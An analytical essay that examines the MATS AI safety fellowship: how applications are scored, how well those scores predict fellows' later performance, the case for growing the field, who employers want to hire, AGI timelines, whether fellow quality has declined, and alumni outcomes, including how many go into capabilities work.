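That summer, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Previously, each stream had reviewed its own. MATS used a large language model (LLM) for much of the new work, first to screen out clearly unsuitable people and then to grade the rest. For the Empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also reduced the research score if an applicant's experience was in a less relevant area. On the four-point scale, a 4 for research in a distant field became 2.4, which lowered the applicant's overall score by 0.8 points. MATS told applicants for the autumn round that they could be disqualified for using an LLM to write any part of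 their applications, unless a particular test allowed it.

### Whether the scores find good researchers

The central score predicts fairly well which applicants the mentors will want. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* looked at Empirical applicants who had reached the mentors. When an applicant whom a stream ranked was compared with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

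It is harder to predict which fellows will do well in the program. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application data from three earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Each analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the explained variation is likely to be due to chance.

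The standard coding test, CodeSignal, did especially badly. MATS (2026) found that it predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings, and recommended dropping it or giving it less weight. The recommendation may be too harsh, because MATS only has ratings for people it admitted, and Kidd has said that many applicants got the maximum score. If nearly all fellows did well on the test, their scores will not distinguish the better ones, even if the test helped to keep out people who could not code.

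In a separate exercise, applicants assessed an imaginary research project. In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of the applicants who scored in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. MATS marked another 24 people as having cheated with AI. Their average score was about the same as the top category's, and three of them still received an offer or a waitlist place.

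According to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were 12 percentage points more likely to be ranked. Streams ranked 15% of repeat applicants and 6% of first-time applicants. These differences don't show that a reference or a second attempt helps in itself, because people who have worked in the field or applied before may be better prepared.

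### Who the fellows are

Fellows are mostly in their twenties, and most do not have a PhD. In summer 2024 their average age was 27, according to Kidd, and the median age of the 12 oldest was 35. Of about 90 fellows, 12 had finished a PhD and 11 were doing one. The proportions were similar in summer 2023, when MATS reported that 13% of fellows had a PhD, 10% were in a PhD program and 88% had at least a bachelor's degree. In the winter of 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that 48% were still studying for a degree.

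Applicants must be 18 by the time the program starts. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, but its advice to applicants is that they should already know the main arguments about AI risk. Labenz, summarizing his interview with Kidd, writes that in practice applicants need to have already produced some research.

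## Why does Kidd want the program to keep growing, and how strong is the case?

Kidd thinks AI safety has far more useful research to do than people to do it, and that training researchers and founders multiplies what the field can achieve. He wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The evidence mostly supports his claim about the amount of work available. It is much less clear whether a shortage of newcomers is what holds the field back, or how much difference MATS makes to the people it trains.

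Kidd was already defending growth in May 2023, when critics complained that AI safety programs were recruiting too fast. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) responded to worries that there were too few jobs, that trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and that newcomers would just adopt their mentors' opinions. On jobs, he replied that alumni were creating some themselves and had already started Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a team at MIRI. On deference to mentors, he said that fellows had to write their own research plans and heard from speakers who disagreed with one another. These measures sound sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence that they made fellows think more independently.

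### Backing many approaches

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS is something like an index fund. It supports many theories of how to make AI safe, including a few long shots, rather than betting on one. He thinks the field has tended to put too much into whichever agenda looked best at the time. Some agendas will fail, and others will work only if somebody else solves a related problem.

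Kidd even sees room for research that would normally take decades. Future AI systems might do that work quickly, especially if people have already made some progress on it. This plan depends on building an AI that speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development in general. Some researchers think that's impossible, because any system capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

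The portfolio argument is a good reason for MATS to cover many research agendas, but a program with only 60 fellows could cover a dozen. To justify growth, Kidd also needs to show that each agenda has room for more people.

### What employers wanted

For MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues, including Kidd, held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes each in early 2024. Kidd has described the interviewees as laboratory leaders and hiring managers, but they also included funders, social scientists and policy experts, so the study covered fewer than 31 teams.

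The study sorted technical talent into three types. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up John Teichman did for MATS, in which he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

| Type | What they do | Examples | Demand in early 2024 | Expected change, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Link theory to experiment and open new research directions | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris | Low, since most small organisations already had one as founder | Most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
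| Iterator | Advance existing directions through rapid experiments | Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda | Highest at AI companies and at organisations with under 10 staff | Still in demand, but less need for junior people who mainly carry out experiments |
| Amplifier | Manage people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to be useful | MATS's research managers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

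One of the 2024 authors later wrote that many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. He thought each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. This supports Kidd's claim that there is plenty to do, but it also suggests that hiring another 50 Iterators without the 10 managers wouldn't work.

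A commenter named Jamie pointed out that asking existing employers is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built around its founder's idea won't be looking for someone with a different idea, even if the field needs one. The rankings were also rough. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were the team's most important hire, although the study had ranked Iterators first at the big AI companies.

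The paper concluded that MATS should favour Iterators, who were easiest to identify, train and place, while taking care not to select against Amplifiers. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI coding tools have made it riskier. In January 2026 Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. He reasons that tools like Claude Code reduce the technical skill a researcher needs, so the ability to manage people and AI agents becomes the scarce skill.

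Teichman's interviews only partly support this. Senior engineers got more out of the tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to place more value on judgement about which research is worth doing. That favours Connectors at least as much as Amplifiers. But MATS mostly trains Iterators, and inexperienced Iterators are the most at risk from automation.

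### How fast would the field have to grow?

Kidd made his most ambitious case for growth in *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025. He argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations or training programs. He also blamed grant makers for holding back young organisations. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, said he had less evidence than he would like, and credited ChatGPT as a co-author.

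By his figures, the number of working safety researchers grows by 25% a year, while applications from prospective MATS mentors grow by 50%. The table shows the effect of different growth rates over eight years.

| Growth per year | Size after eight years |
|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 6 times |
| 1.33-fold | 10 times |
| 1.5-fold | 26 times |
| 1.78-fold | 100 times |

At its current growth rate, the field would miss even the bottom of Kidd's range. If the number of researchers grew as fast as mentor applications, the field would fall well within that range. But applications measure interest, and MATS had only recently begun to advertise. The target is also hard to assess because Kidd did not explain why the field needs to be 10 or 100 times larger.

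The 1.25 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which he also estimated that non-technical safety work was growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, it would be about eight times as large in eight years, still short of ten times. McAleese thanks Kidd in the post, so their figures may not be entirely independent.

Training more people will raise the growth rate only if employers can take them on. Teichman found that many could not, even when they had the money, because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, similarly concluded that the technical research field was good at producing young researchers but short of senior ones to mentor them. Kidd largely agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the main constraint on a fast-growing team is whether a new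 person is good enough to justify the extra management. He also said he believed one manager at Anthropic had 18 direct reports.

There is also a precedent for recruiting too early. Kidd told Haimes that in the summer of 2022 everyone moved to the Bay Area and very few got jobs. He thought the move was about two years too soon.

MATS can still help under these conditions, because employers for whom a bad hire would be very damaging rely heavily on references from people they trust. A fellow leaves with a reference from a known researcher and a piece of work to show. The program also needs little supervision from the field. At the minimum of an hour per fellow per week, mentors spend 1,440 hours on a twelve-week cohort of 120, less than one person working full time for a year. The real total is probably several times higher, but even that seems worthwhile for 120 trained researchers, though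 less so if many of them then couldn't find anyone to manage them.

Kidd's solution is to get more people to start organisations, because founders create jobs instead of competing for them. But another commenter on the essay struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder. If that's right, new organisations need the same small group of senior people as existing ones. Habryka, who also wanted more organisations, objected that the most prominent founders to come out of AI safety were arguably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He expected many new founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. Kidd knew of two such startups, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought were promoting safety.

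Given all this, MATS's new track for founders and its planned residency for senior researchers make sense. The case for simply adding more places for Iterators is weaker.

### What if there is less time?

The eight-year target also assumes that the field has eight years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In January 2026 Kidd was planning around a median date of 2033 for AGI, which he took from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. He also mentioned the AI Futures Project's new forecast of 2030 to 2032, which two MATS fellows had helped to write.

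Nathan Young's average of several forecasts put the arrival of AGI at 2030, and Kidd said he wouldn't bet against that. Even the Metaculus date, mid-2033, is slightly less than eight years after Kidd's essay. If AGI arrived around 2030, the field would have only about four years to grow. It would be 2.4 times larger at the current rate, or five times larger if it grew 1.5-fold each year.

New fellows also take time to train. Someone who applied in September 2026 for the winter 2027 program will finish the default extension around the end of October 2027. If AGI arrives by 2028, many fellows in later cohorts will start their careers after AI has taken over much of the work they trained for. If the field grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be only 2.25 times its present size after two years, compared with 1.6 times at the current rate.

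Kidd argues that people should worry more about early AGI because it would leave less time for research and policy. That makes safety work more urgent, but it favours people who can contribute immediately over those who need a year of training. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for more newcomers, unless governments or companies slow AI down or human researchers remain useful for some time after AGI arrives.

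### Have the fellows got worse?

Kidd wrote in his essay that he didn't really understand the worry about diluting the field. If recruitment brings in weaker people, programs and grant makers can keep their standards high, and forums can moderate more strictly. Even if the average researcher were weaker, he expected a larger field to do more good overall.

Habryka replied that filtering is not so easy, because people who identify with a field and then get turned away may push it to lower its standards, and applicants learn to look like whatever the selectors want. He compared this to grade inflation at elite universities. Kidd said he had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

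Habryka was astonished. He thought the median fellow had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half the fellows finished the program unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect. He cited MATS's falling acceptance rate. He also said that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal programming test had risen, though he had no charts ready.

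The acceptance rate can't settle the argument, and Kidd said he had not meant it to. Suppose 30 out of 90 applicants get in one year, and the next year the same 90 apply along with 600 people who have no chance. The same 30 get in, but the acceptance rate falls from 33% to 4.3%. Habryka added that he would expect the rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

Kidd's other measures are better, but mostly track technical skill. CodeSignal scores are the weakest, since MATS later found that they barely correlated with mentors' ratings of fellows. Mentor ratings are more informative, but Habryka suspected that they were rising because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. Kidd basically agreed and considered it a good thing. He also thought that Connectors had become a smaller share of each cohort, though their number had generally grown.

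Kidd and Habryka could both be right, since fellows may have become better at running experiments and worse at explaining why the experiments matter. Kidd wants people who can carry out research and thinks they can learn strategy on the job. Habryka cares little about extra technical skill and is reluctant to recruit people who don't seem deeply worried about extinction.

The most useful outside account comes from someone who participated in both the fourth program (summer 2023) and the eighth (summer 2025), and who guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth program had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent. Some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned. This is one person's impression, and they may have been harder to impress the second time. Still, their account fits neither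 the steady improvement Kidd describes nor Habryka's claim about half the fellows. It suggests that the selection process had got better at rejecting weak candidates but worse at finding unusual ones.

Some decline in commitment was probably unavoidable because, as another commenter noted, people who had cared about AI safety for years mostly applied early. MATS could check for any further decline by comparing how the same mentors rated fellows in different cohorts, which is roughly what Habryka asked for.

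### What happens to the alumni?

Most alumni seem to work in AI safety, but the figures all come from MATS or Kidd and don't all measure the same thing.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, but only 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% as employees or interns and 29% independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

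In January 2026 Kidd said that 80% of 446 alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, then clarified that some were independent researchers living on grants. MATS had reported the 80% for a smaller group, fellows who finished before 2025. By late 2026, MATS reported that 75% of pre-2026 alumni worked in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The drop could have come from adding the 2025 fellows rather than from people leaving. If the older group stayed at 80%, an overall figure of 75% would mean that about two-thirds of the 2025 fellows were in the field. That would be a decent result, since many of them had only recently finished.

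A high placement rate doesn't show that MATS caused the placements. The program picks strong candidates, and according to the 2024 talent study, it is more reliable to choose people who are "90 percent of the way there". When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done, allowing several answers, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% chose a technology company outside alignment. MATS probably redirected some of them and gave others a faster or better start.

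The alumni's own accounts also suggest this. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 10% thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, whom MATS considered more engaged and successful than alumni in general. The benefits they named included better skills (32 respondents), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Much of what MATS provides therefore seems to be credibility and contacts. These help fellows get hired, but they help the field less if an equally good person would otherwise have filled the job.

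MATS also advertises more than 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. This is a lot of research that others have found useful. But fellows write many of their papers with established mentors, who would have published something anyway.

Former fellows' organisations are more persuasive evidence. One survey respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex all went through the program, and Kidd named all three among its mentors in January 2026. Kidd describes a multiplier effect in which former fellows create jobs and supervise new people. But a cohort twice the size might not produce twice as many fellows who do this.

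A better test would compare fellows with applicants who nearly got in. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 applicants who did not get an offer. If those applicants did almost as well as the fellows over the next few years, the program's effect would be small. Kidd has endorsed the idea of a "GiveWell for AI safety", modelled on the charity evaluator, but said that funding it himself would be a conflict of interest.

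### Does the training feed capabilities work?

Critics also worry that MATS helps AI companies with capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Few alumni seem to do this work directly. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) did, and Kidd estimated in November 2025 that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at the companies that build the most advanced models.

Many more do safety work for businesses. Kidd first wrote that 27% worked at frontier companies, then clarified that 27% of the alumni working in AI safety were at for-profit companies of any kind. He said 80% of alumni worked in safety, so this is about 22% of all alumni. The share at frontier companies must be smaller, because the 22% also includes startups.

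In his 2023 reply, Kidd argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and that MATS deterred careerists by paying less than industry and requiring knowledge of AI safety. He valued one extra typical fellow working on safety at five to ten typical capabilities researchers, partly because many capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". On those numbers, MATS could lose a few people from each cohort to capabilities research and still do much more good than harm. But the ratio was a guess, and an alumnus hired to improve a frontier model would not be a typical capabilities researcher. The safeguards have also weakened. In 2023 MATS recruited mainly through word of mouth and AI safety channels. It has since sponsored NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and no longer requires experience in AI safety.

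A commenter who had recruited for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 said their clearest effect on anyone was persuading one person to take AI safety seriously. That person then left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd sympathised and acknowledged that some companies his alumni join might later turn out to be harmful. He had no solution beyond encouraging people to choose their careers carefully.

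Counting job titles also doesn't address the harder objection that safety research can itself make AI more powerful. Labenz gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models follow human wishes, but it also made the models much more useful and commercially attractive. Kidd did not dispute this and said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was undecided about whether the method had done more good than harm, though he thought someone else would soon have invented it.

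Kidd defends this by arguing that companies will build AGI regardless, because there is so much money in it, so the best option is to make safety cheap enough that they adopt it. Habryka thinks that safety researchers at these companies have achieved little, and that working there has pushed many people to understate the danger. If he is right, a larger MATS could do harm even if every fellow got a job in safety. The alumni figures can't resolve that disagreement, because they count safety jobs at AI companies as successes.
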